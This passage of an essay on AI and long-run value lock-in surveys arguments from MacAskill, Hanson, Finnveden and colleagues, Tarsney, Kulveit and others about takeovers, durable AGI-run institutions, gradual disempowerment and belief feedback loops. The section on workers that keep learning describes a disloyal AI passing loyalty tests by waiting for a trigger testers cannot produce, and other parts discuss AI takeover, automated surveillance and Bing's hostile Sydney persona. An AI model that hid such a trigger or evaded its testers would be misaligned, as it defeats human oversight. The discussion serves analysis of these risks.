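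### A winner who keeps the future open

The last step in the argument is that the winner will choose to make its position permanent. Some historical evidence supports this. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. These cases are good evidence that rulers often want to entrench their beliefs, but Mary's failure shows that they don't always succeed.

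MacAskill also argues that well-meaning winners would be tempted to settle the future. Someone who believes in democracy may think it reckless to leave any chance that fascists will take over in three hundred years. Ill-meaning winners may be more common, because people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. MacAskill thinks dictators are unlikely to reflect carefully when nobody can argue with them.

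Whoever gained a decisive advantage might use it with restraint. The American nuclear monopoly may have been such an advantage, and the United States let it lapse. Kokotajlo suggests that people who built the first superintelligence and kept control of it might use it only to help the United Nations stop unauthorised AGI projects. A participant in Grace's reading group described an AI with ultimate power that would let human history continue normally except when it had to prevent an existential catastrophe, so most people might hardly notice it.

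But a winner who gave up power would leave the next contender free to seize it. To keep the future open, the winner has to prevent anyone else from closing it, possibly for a very long time. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because we have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He hopes such institutions could protect a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

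Restraint is also fragile because every new leader has to choose it again, and any one of them can end it by choosing permanent rule. A founder could guard against this by dividing power or by building AI systems that refuse to help a leader impose such rule. This would fix a few rules about how people may use power but could leave most of the long-run future undecided, so an explosion with a clear winner need not settle very much.

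### Whether a takeover needs an explosion

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson agrees that the future could be very large and matters a great deal. But he thinks MacAskill mixes up two different ways values could stop changing. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition without a central ruler might favour the fittest values until they became the most common.

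MacAskill's most dramatic claims concern a takeover, and they rely partly on the fact that AI need never die. Hanson replies that immortality doesn't produce a takeover, since we can easily imagine a world of competing immortals. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Immortality doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also changes and tends to stop working well as it gets older.

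MacAskill's argument requires a power that keeps its values stable and imposes them on everyone else. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close to producing one is an intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom described, and he is sceptical of such explosions. He objects that MacAskill says slower scenarios matter too but doesn't try to show how they could have the same result. Hanson also expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though its values would have been locked in until then.

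Hanson may well be right about the book, but a takeover does not require an explosion. Suppose an alliance starts with half of world output and grows at a constant 5% a year, while everyone else grows at a constant 2%. Neither rate is extraordinary, but after a century the alliance would have 95% of world output. Throughout that time, it would have to prevent its rivals from copying its technology. In the twentieth century, poorer countries such as Japan and China grew faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. The rivals would also have a century to fight back or break the alliance up. Slow dominance is therefore possible but difficult, and an explosion would make it much easier.

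Even if no country won, two of equal strength could sign a treaty and build it into the AI systems that run their armies and police. Each would need to be able to inspect the other's systems, and MacAskill expects better methods of understanding AI to make this possible. Both might gain, because they could stop spending money on weapons and living under the threat of war.

Hanson himself raises a similar worry, that any central power strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might make its own values permanent. He offers this as a criticism of MacAskill's proposals, but it also describes how regulation could lead to lasting central rule without an explosion or conquest. Slower progress would give governments more time to negotiate the creation of such a power, though they might see less need for it without an emergency.

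## Lasting institutions built with AGI at any speed

A power that came to dominate the world through a treaty or slow conquest would fix the long-run future only if it lasted. In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could keep such a power in place for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume roughly human-level AI, and their argument does not depend on it improving itself rapidly.

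The argument requires AI that can do any human job, enough understanding of that AI to give it the goals people choose, and enough computing power to run many copies. A civilisation could reach that level of technology in five years or in five hundred. If the argument works, lock-in doesn't require an intelligence explosion, though an explosion might still be the most likely route to it.

### Storing goals in minds

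The founders of an institution usually write down what they want, but the text leaves most of it out. The Bible has influenced people for thousands of years, yet nobody can ask its writers about genetic engineering. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind as well as a text. That mind could be a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of somebody's brain in software, if anyone learns how to make one. Otherwise, the founders could train an AGI to understand their purposes, discuss hundreds of difficult cases with it and then store it. MacAskill compares consulting such a system to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

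Suppose a constitution guarantees free elections forever. Eight hundred years later, most citizens are software and can copy themselves. If every copy gets a vote, the richest citizen can win any election by buying enough computers. The constitution doesn't cover this, so officials start up the stored mind, explain the problem and ask for a ruling. They then shut it down and start again from the original for the next difficult case, so that earlier cases can't influence its views.

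But the mind has to learn a lot about those eight centuries before it can judge, and its ruling may depend on who explains them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting up many copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. Some copies could also advise on what the others should hear. If the copies still disagreed, they could vote.

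### What copying can and cannot fix

Keeping extra copies of data protects it extremely well against small hardware faults. If each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If a system stores each bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day, a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would still pick up about two million errors in that time. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the petabyte falls to about 1 in 10,000. Backups in other cities would protect the data against earthquakes and fires, as long as somebody kept replacing worn-out machines.

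Voting can do the same for decisions. Suppose each copy of a judge is wrong 1% of the time and the copies err independently. A majority of three is wrong if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. The table also shows the expected time until an institution's first wrong ruling if it faced one crucial decision a year. The last two columns are for the case where one error in ten comes instead from a flaw that affects every copy at once.

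| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Average wait | Wrong majority, some shared errors | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years | 0.12% | 800 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.10% | 1,000 years |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 80 million years | 0.10% | 1,000 years |

A few extra judges add millions of years to the expected wait before a vote goes wrong if their errors are independent, but if the errors are shared, the wait never gets much beyond a thousand years, however many copies vote. Identical minds that hear identical evidence will mostly make identical mistakes, so it helps to vary what they hear. This only makes errors more independent if they come from how the case was presented, because every copy will have the original mind's blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only to correct drift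 that is effectively random, and they claim independence only for small hardware faults.

### Workers that keep learning

A judge that always starts afresh has little chance to change. But an institution also needs engineers, police and administrators, and they have to learn on the job. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can alter them, and AGI's values may be similar. Error correction doesn't protect against this value drift, because a program whose goals change as it learns may be running exactly as written.

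Finnveden and colleagues would reset AI workers to a well-tested state whenever the job allowed. An engineer who needs months of accumulated knowledge can't be reset every day, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. These supervisors might not understand every choice, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic. The workers could aim to do whatever the central judges would want, and ask when unsure, so they wouldn't need their own interpretations of the founders' values. This would also make them easier to test, because a tester could compare a worker's guess about a ruling with the ruling itself.

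Testers could put a system through thousands of simulated emergencies to see whether it stayed loyal. But a disloyal system could wait for a signal that no tester could produce. For example, it might behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a particular huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. So testers would also need to understand the system's internal workings well enough to discover such a plan, or supervise it closely whenever it received an input they could not have simulated. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop AGI that was transparent enough. They also warn that resetting and testing minds like this would seriously wrong people, and might also seriously wrong AI.

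Finnveden and colleagues expect aligning AI with such an institution to be easier than the usual alignment problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. An institution that already ruled the world would need only human-level AI. It could ban more capable rivals, so its own systems could be slow and very expensive to check. If developers never solved even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues would expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

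Slow progress would give developers more time to study human-level AI before they had to control anything more capable. The extra time would help an aspiring dictator as much as it would help people who wanted a humane and flexible constitution.

### Removing what ended earlier regimes

The same systems would also deal with foreign powers, death, new technology and rebellion, the four things that brought down past regimes. A world government would have no foreign powers to fear, and neither would a group of powers whose weapons all enforced the same treaty.

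An AGI ruler wouldn't age, and backups in a hundred cities would help it survive assassination attempts. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of it. Values could also stop changing between generations, because people would choose the values of the AI systems they created and perhaps those of their children. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would probably support the regime, since someone would have designed them to. Moral progress could also stop without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure their children agreed with them.

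Even before technological maturity, inventions would put less pressure on an AGI to change its goals than they have put on people. Farming made people more willing to accept hierarchy, but an AGI could adopt the most productive way of working without coming to value it for its own sake.

To prevent rebellion, rulers could automate the army, the police and every essential service, so that no strike or mutiny could bring them down. They could also assign a loyal AGI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting chips that could probably do as many calculations as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, but the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold each decade. Even at the lower rate, the cost would be about $2,400 after 20 years. If prices fell half as quickly as that, reaching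 $2,400 would take 40 years.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that rulers would need to watch everyone so closely. It would probably be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main worry is hacking, because a highly centralised world might be easier to disable in a single attack.

### Goals spread across a whole society

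Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, sees why values might eventually stop changing, like a golf ball that rolls around a course for a long time before falling into a hole and staying there. But he leans towards thinking that values would be hard to stabilize. Future AGI might consist of a huge number of interacting systems, with no single set of goals stored anywhere. What such a society did would depend on the balance of influence among its parts, and that balance could shift even if every part kept its own goals. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so without strong safeguards, AGI might make values change faster than they do now.

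This is a good objection to the idea that a world of competing AGI systems would stabilize on its own. It is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to store one institution's goals separately and give that institution power over everyone else. Tomasik accepts that a central government might achieve something like this in a digital society, since it could edit rebellious impulses out of its citizens.

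He also doubts that goals would survive repeated self-improvement, and quotes Yudkowsky on the danger of an AI rewriting itself without proving that each change is safe. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through a billion of them safely is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Proofs might solve this problem, but they seem extremely difficult for AI that learns its behaviour from data.

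The danger depends on the number of rewrites and the risk of each. An institution that settles for human-level AI might rewrite its systems a hundred times and then stop, with a total risk of about 0.01%. An intelligence explosion could involve far more rewrites, and competition might leave little time to check them. So an explosion could make stable goals harder to achieve, at least until it ended.

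Tomasik expects that even if goals eventually become fixed, they will have drifted so far by then that people alive today might find them completely alien. Lock-in would still be possible, but people today would be less likely to be able to choose what gets locked in.

### Organisations and software that still change

Hanson objects that firms, nations and computer programs can all outlive their makers without keeping their values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* adds that there are many good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module, protected from everything else it learns.

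A firm changes as its staff, customers and rivals change, and nobody can bring back the founder as she was on the first day. A program from 1990 can still be identical to the original, but it often stops working because the computers and other programs around it have changed. Similarly, an AGI's stored goal could stay exactly the same for a million years and become steadily less useful as a guide to what to do. The institution would then have to update its systems and risk letting its goals drift, or prevent the world from changing very much.

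A government that ruled everywhere could choose stagnation, but one with rivals probably couldn't for long. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that AI with protected values might suffer much less internal drift than people do, but he still expects its values to drift because of competition and shifts in influence. Karnofsky, who is much more sympathetic to lock-in, also thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can end the competition than about whether software can keep its goals.

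### Mistakes that pass every check

Some readers of the paper on AGI and lock-in have raised a harder problem. A civilisation could lock in the goal of creating as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems could then find an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing. The reset copies and the supervisors would therefore vote unanimously to accept it, and the civilisation would rebuild itself into something with no happiness.

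Finnveden and colleagues suggest several warning signs. Copies that know less might reject what better-informed copies accept, or the verdict might depend on the order in which the copies hear the arguments. The institution could then avoid the subject and choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best. But these methods work only if someone remains unconvinced by the bad argument, and in this example nobody does.

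A very cautious institution could ban philosophy altogether, but it might have to ban new technology too, because new technologies raise philosophical questions. For instance, before using a machine that destroys the brain it scans, people would want to know whether the person survives as software. Banning both might be safer, but it could leave the institution stuck on Earth when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. It would also give up most of what a civilisation might want from the future, so some people who could lock in their values this way would refuse to.

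If a mistake changed an institution's goal and passed every check, the institution would protect the new goal with the same mechanisms that had protected the old one, and could lock in values that nobody had chosen. If such mistakes kept happening, though, the future would remain unpredictable. Institutions willing to think carefully about ethics might also all reach similar conclusions. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues say, only institutions that refused to think carefully about ethics could keep a wide variety of other values.

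### What a million years would require

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a simple way to model how long an effect lasts. Suppose that events capable of erasing it happen at a constant rate r. The probability that none has happened by time t is

P(t) = e^(−rt)

and the average wait for the first is 1/r. If r is one in a million a year, the effect lasts a million years on average. It has a 37% chance of lasting at least that long, and a 0.005% chance of lasting ten million years. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, r would have to be below about seven in ten trillion a year.

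An event counts towards r if it ends an institution or if it would have brought about the same institution anyway. Suppose a treaty banning a weapon would last for a million years, but the powers would have signed an identical one 50 years later if they had not signed it today. Signing it today then makes a difference for only 50 years. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for human extinction, because people can later undo a reform or achieve it without the original reformers. The AGI systems described above could make a reform much harder to undo, but the reform might still have happened without the original reformers. An institution could therefore last forever and still have little path-dependent effect.

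Natural disasters give some idea of how demanding these rates are. Ord puts the chance that one permanently ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. This risk alone would limit the average lifetime of a civilisation like ours to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI-run civilisation could last much longer. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are a global danger mainly because their dust would block sunlight and kill plants, but machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored fuel.

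They are especially confident that a society on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are least confident about keeping AI loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. This seems reason to take the trillion-year case seriously but not to be confident in it, especially as no electronic computer is yet a hundred years old.

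Uncertainty about r also makes very long survival more likely than the average value of r would suggest. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a thousand a year or one in a million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 18%, nearly all of it from the case where r is low. At the average of the two rates, about one in two thousand a year, the chance would be close to zero. An institution that had already lasted 10,000 years would almost certainly be in the low-r case. As Tarsney points out, someone who doesn't know r should lower their estimate of it the longer an effect has survived. So it is consistent to think that an AGI-run institution would probably fail within a few thousand years but has a real chance of lasting for millions.

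### Lock-in escape velocity

The rate may also fall because rulers work to lower it. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a short hold on power turns into a permanent one.

Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in each period, and the first period lasts ten years, with each later one twice as long as the last. They would have a 42% chance of ruling for 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, and a 15% chance of ruling for 37 periods, or more than a trillion years. If the risk also halved each period, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. These figures assume that the leaders can keep reducing every danger, since any danger that stayed constant from year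 to year would eventually remove them from power.

Starting with a short hold on power is also easier. According to Finnveden and colleagues, rulers could spread the effort over centuries, learn from experience how to build more stable AGI, and put off deciding which values to make permanent. Much of the work might be the same however long they meant to rule, such as setting up a body to enforce international agreements or rebuilding a government so that it can continuously check its AI systems. Once rulers had done this work to get through the next few decades, they might be able to extend their rule a hundredfold with little more effort.

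MacAskill expects AGI soon and explosive progress after it, so the leaders in his scenario don't have to wait long for better tools. Slow progress would make the early steps harder. Suppose a regime faces a total risk of losing power of 10% a year until it can automate its army and police. If this takes ten years, the regime has a 37% chance of surviving until then. If it takes a century, the chance is about one in 20,000, and its original leaders will have died of old age.

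But this difference affects who fixes the future more than whether anyone does. If one regime falls, another takes its place, so somebody will be in power when the tools arrive. Slower progress could allow more governments to come and go while the tools existed, and Karnofsky thinks even a few years under one that wanted lock-in might be enough to achieve it. But slower progress would also give people more time to agree on safeguards, so it is not obvious whether it makes lock-in more or less likely overall.

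Escape velocity therefore requires the means of keeping power to improve faster than the threats to it, whatever the overall speed of progress. That could happen in a world whose economy grew by 2% a year, if new weapons and ideologies also appeared slowly, but it could fail to happen in an intelligence explosion if each month brought a danger that the previous month's defences couldn't stop. The early part of the process can be slow. For example, the values of the American founders would only have to survive ordinary growth until somebody built them into AGI.

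## How gradual change could settle the future

The future could also become fixed gradually, as companies, governments and individuals make choices that seem sensible at the time, such as buying a cheaper service or trusting a helpful adviser, and slowly lose the ability to choose anything else. Nobody would need to seize power suddenly, try to keep it like a regime that reaches lock-in escape velocity, or build an institution to last for millions of years, as Forethought imagines.

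### Societies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but much of the rest comes from being needed. A hospital pays a nurse because it needs her work, and a café sells her coffee because she has wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century.

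If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay people. Companies that kept their human staff out of loyalty would lose business to companies that didn't. Even expecting this could weaken people's position, because fewer students would train for jobs they thought AI was about to take.

People might not notice the change at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 12%. Their total pay doubles, but they have much less say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages are poor evidence that this danger has passed, because in a simplified model inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while and then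 collapse before AI has automated every task.

Governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. This dependence has given states a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. States that live mainly on oil revenue need taxes less, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that can ignore their citizens more easily. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has remained a democracy since finding oil in the 1960s, but it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No society has ever been able to do without people, so nobody can test the central claim directly.

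Until now, beliefs and customs have needed people to pass them on. If a belief ruined the communities that held it, it usually disappeared with them. AI that writes, recommends and discusses ideas could keep such a belief going regardless of what it did to people. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted conversations with Sydney online, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney. Sydney has done little harm, but it shows that AI can help a pattern of behaviour spread.

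### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the governments expected to restrain them, and that governments can likewise influence voters. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly lobby against rules that protect human jobs, then use the extra profits to lobby harder.

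Fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government could cut the payments with little fear of a strike or an uprising.

Much depends on whom the AI serves. If every citizen had an AI adviser as capable as the government's, even people without jobs might be able to understand policies, organise and bargain. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its user wants would not be enough, because a company's AI would help the company replace its staff. But the company's owners are people, so this alone would leave a small group in control. For people to lose control altogether, the owners would have to hand their own decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push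 them into this, since AI may work too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely.

All of this could happen without an intelligence explosion. It would still require AI that outperforms people at almost everything, which is close to AGI, but that AI could arrive slowly and then stop improving.

### Damage that accumulates

Gradual change could also end in collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes one of these outcomes through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't survive a shock it could once have withstood.

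Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

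The cyberattack starts the collapse, but a healthier society might have repaired its grids and recovered. Without the attack, a banking crisis or an epidemic might have had the same effect a few years later. The slow damage therefore does more than the cyberattack to decide the outcome.

To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker one to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. A worldwide collapse would leave fewer undamaged regions to help with rebuilding, but survivors would have centuries to try, and the scenario doesn't explain why they would all fail.

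### When people and chatbots learn from each other

AI could also narrow the range of beliefs people hold while society continues to function. Companies train chatbots on what people write, people learn from the chatbots, and companies then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this loop could lead a whole population to a false belief that new evidence can no longer change.

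In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone measures it in each round, with random error, so anyone who just averaged their own measurements would eventually find the answer. But the users also take account of the AI's estimate, and the AI takes account of theirs. The users don't realise that the AI's estimate already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

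Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which evidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and weights of 0.2 in both directions, the factor is 4. Old evidence then multiplies so quickly that new measurements hardly matter. As in Pólya's urn, early chance events largely determine the outcome, and roughly nine-tenths of the group's eventual belief comes from what its members thought in the first five rounds, however many accurate measurements they make later.

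Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, any weights above 0.1 satisfy it. But this depends on how the AI combines its users' views. If it treats their average as a single opinion, each user gets a weight of 1/100 and the factor is just λ₂, so the group goes wrong only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also note that people check facts and that AI can learn from sources other than its users, but they leave open how far this would counteract the loop.

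They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people believed the authority was an expert, but it only summarised what they had told it. They discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every topic, their views became more alike and ended near one extreme. The average view on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the simulated people received no new evidence that could have shown them the authority was wrong, and real people might not defer to it so easily.

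To study real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year on a site called WildChat. They arranged the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured how closely related two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. On their scale, 0 means all the ideas are identical and 1 means they are all unrelated. They looked mainly at ideas about morality, politics and religion.

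The diversity of these ideas fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of either model, although other measures of diversity gave an unclear result for one switch. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change didn't just reflect different people using the site. All six of their estimates linked new versions to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

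This is some evidence that new versions affect what people write, but Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. A new version might be especially good at certain tasks, so people use it more for those tasks without changing their beliefs. Diversity could also fall because people are learning the truth. And a year of conversations can't show that a change is permanent. Even a real loss of diversity would be a long way from lock-in, because users could switch to another company's model, the company could change its training methods, or the next generation could reject its parents' beliefs.

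### Competition without a winner

Values could also become more alike because some of them help their holders multiply. Groups whose values lead them to invest more, have more children or make more copies of themselves become a larger part of the population, even if nobody wins or wants this result. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson contrasts this decentralised competition with a takeover.

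Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, with the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or become farmers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

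Something similar could happen among AI workers that can copy and modify themselves. Employers would make more copies of those that worked hardest, and the workers might gradually lose every interest that didn't help them do their jobs, as whales lost their legs. Bostrom has suggested an extreme case in which they would also stop being conscious, if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

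The result of the competition could last because no new practice ever gave anyone an advantage over the existing ones. Even if the competition stopped, it might already have changed what the survivors wanted, so they would be free to choose their future but would do so with values the competition had given them.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that were profitable but unwanted. Without a world government, countries or other groups could agree to restrain themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. Failing that, communities could ignore competition and live as they liked if holding territory or resources were much easier than seizing them, a condition called defence-dominance.

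If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a world government, a 60% chance of strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 60% chance of defence-dominance if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4³, or 6.4%. To get it below 1%, each chance would have to rise to about 79%. Assadi doesn't endorse particular figures, but he argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being quite confident about several difficult questions.

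The argument depends on competition being strong enough to control the outcome, and today it often isn't. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Assadi suggests that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. If people with certain values start as 1% of the population and multiply 1% faster each year than everyone else, they need about 920 years to reach 99%. If a new technology removes their advantage after 50 years, they will have reached only 1.6%.

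Slow technological change gives selection more time to work, while an intelligence explosion might delay selection's effects until invention stopped. Hanson expects values to converge much faster if central organisations regulate competition, so a world government might prevent a future shaped by selection but fix humanity's values sooner.

### Whether the same values would win anyway

Competition would not lock anything in if the same values would win from any starting point, because a well-informed observer could have predicted the result all along. In the example above, people with the 1% advantage eventually dominate whether they start as 1% of the population or as half of it, though starting as half gets them to 99% about 460 years sooner.

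But selection acts on behaviour, and people with different values can behave the same way. One society may want to fill the world with temples and another with concert halls, yet both may spend the next thousand years building factories first. If they grow equally fast, selection favours neither. When groups of both kinds split at random at the same average rate and none die out, each kind's share of the total behaves exactly like a colour's share in Pólya's urn, so early history decides the outcome.

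Which values are most successful can also depend on what everyone else values. Trustworthy people may do well among others like them but badly among cheats. If each set of values does better when more people hold it, whichever becomes more common early on can take over, as when drivers settle on one side of the road.

Competition could make some features of the future predictable while leaving others to chance. It will probably favour those willing to grow and defend themselves, almost regardless of where society starts, but it is much less likely to determine what people or AI systems eventually do with what they gain.

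### Whether people could correct the mistake in time

The main objection to all these routes is that slow change gives people time to notice problems and fix them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, while people and organisations stay in control. For example, automated trading seems to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly, and regulators responded with new limits on trading. Their general approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, or making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

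In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they leave out the people who would organise against AI. Kasirzadeh does mention resistance to surveillance, but in her account it leads only to more surveillance. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is happening, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank by causing a run on it. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI exists.

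He is probably right that people would fight to keep their influence, but conflict doesn't always correct mistakes. A movement against AI might win good laws, or it might frighten a government into building a surveillance system that makes later protests impossible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may lose the power to reverse a gradual loss of influence while they are still deciding what to do about it. If people lose 2% of their remaining influence each year and need at least half of what they have today to reverse the trend, they have about 34 years to act. If they become seriously worried only after losing 40% of their influence, they have nine years left, or 18 years if the decline is half as fast. Slower change gives people more time, but they still face a deadline and may not know when it is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major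 company decisions that AI makes, so that the decline is easier to see.

This reply doesn't apply to every kind of harm. The Flash Crash left regulators as powerful as before, so they could study what had gone wrong and change the rules. If AI took over most jobs and most of the work of government, people who wanted to change the rules would have lost much of their power to do so. Resilience works much better against problems like the Flash Crash. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Faster diffusion could help people use AI to protect themselves, but it could also lead institutions to stop needing them sooner.

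One country might also be unable to correct the problem alone. If it kept people in jobs that AI could do better, it might fall behind rivals that did not, so it would need their agreement or strong defences. Countries cooperated to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but those chemicals had substitutes, and giving up much of the benefit of AI would be a far greater sacrifice.

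*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which more and more of people's work consists of controlling AI. They say they don't know what will come after that world, so their case for optimism covers decades, not the long-run future. If people keep the role of controlling AI, they also keep much of their power to correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that role to disappear too, because organisations that don't wait for human approval will outcompete those that do.

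## The end of growth and the settlement of space

Even if people kept control of AI and corrected every mistake in time, the economy could not keep growing at its present rate for long by cosmic standards. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. The economy then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

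1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could reach another large galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

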